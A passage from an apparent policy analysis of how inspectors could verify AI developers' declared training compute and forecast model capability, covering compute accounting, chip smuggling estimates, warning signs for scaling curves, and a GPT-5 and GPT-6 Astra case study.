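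It is also hard for an inspector to tell from scores that something is wrong. Suppose the inspector knows that a developer's recipe hasn't changed and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the scatter is 4.3x for both models, the new model would have to perform as if it had 29 times its declared compute before the inspector could raise an alarm. With scatter of 2.7x the figure is 10 times, and with 1.8x it is about 4 times. Real inspectors don't know that the recipe is unchanged, so they would need an even larger discrepancy.

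The compute figure must also be independent of the score. Epoch AI lists 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus but notes that it inferred this from the model's benchmark results. That inference assumes normal efficiency, so using the figure to measure Anthropic's efficiency would be circular.

The most direct way to tell whether a developer made its recipe three times as efficient or hid compute is for an inspector to train small models with the old and new recipes, using the same known amount of compute for each. The new recipe should show the threefold gain only if the developer didn't hide compute. The test could miss a gain that appears only in large models, and it works only if the developer hands over the recipe it really used.

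If a model's weights are open, anyone can count its parameters, so a developer that declared only a third of its final run's compute must have trained on three times as many tokens as it said, for example 45 trillion instead of 15 trillion. Any other undeclared compute must have been used outside that run, for example on an undisclosed teacher model. For closed models, the parameter count is uncertain too.

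Knowing how many chips a developer owns is of limited help in forecasting the compute behind its next model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, estimates the capacity of the largest site at the time. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so such a site could supply the missing compute in our example in about a day and a half. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a large fleet doesn't imply a large final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses, but a company-wide estimate cannot show how much went into one model.

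Some hardware may not appear in official records. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 75,000. At the speed of an H100 and 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, though they may well be spread among many buyers.

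Compute accounting would give stronger evidence. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. They can repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. Inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers could reveal chips or training runs missing from the register.

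Much of this isn't ready, because repeating the work requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, and a developer could divide a hidden run among several smaller sites. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can help establish whether the researchers found a better method or just used more chips, which scores can't do.

### Signs that the old curve no longer applies

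The procedure assumes that the next model is similar enough to the last one that the same line is a useful starting point. Several signs can show, before or soon after a release, that this assumption may be wrong.

| Sign | Problem for the forecast | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rises although training compute falls | The recipe has changed more than the expected drift allows | Fit a new line |
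| Post-training takes a growing share of compute | Pretraining compute no longer represents the whole run | Count both stages, or forecast the base model only |
| The developer switches to a mixture of experts | Inactive parameters raise scores at little extra compute | Start from an earlier mixture of experts, if there is one |
| The last model scored near the top of the test | The slope flattens | Use a harder test |
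| Gains are concentrated in one skill | A single multiplier describes none of the skills well | Make a separate forecast for each skill |
| Smaller models of the new generation all miss the line | The whole generation has shifted | Update the forecast before the flagship arrives |

Even a single flagship model's scores can differ enough between skills to matter. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering on Epoch AI's capability index. A broader change may first appear across many developers at once. Ho and colleagues suggest using their stitched index to detect sudden accelerations in capability, and detecting one would be a reason to check every developer's curve.

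GPT-5 is an example of how a forecast can get both compute and efficiency wrong. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer. Instead, OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

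Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to reasoning training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the earlier post-training. This is in line with Ho and Berg's rough estimate of a tenfold gain.

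If the successor to the 60% model in the worked example used half as much compute, the old curve would predict 54%. A tenfold gain from reasoning training would raise that to 72%. A forecaster who knew the successor's exact compute but didn't know about the reasoning training would expect a decline and instead see a large improvement.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too much time and experimental compute while competitors were releasing strong models. Although the final training run used less compute, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

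Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, reasoning training would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight. From then on, increasing reasoning training would raise total compute almost as fast as increasing pretraining once did. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

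Epoch AI's forecast got the direction right. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI made the forecast by asking why compute had fallen and whether the cause could last. Extending the latest trend would have given the wrong answer twice, first that GPT-5 would use 100 times as much compute as its predecessor, and then that GPT-6 would use even less than GPT-5.
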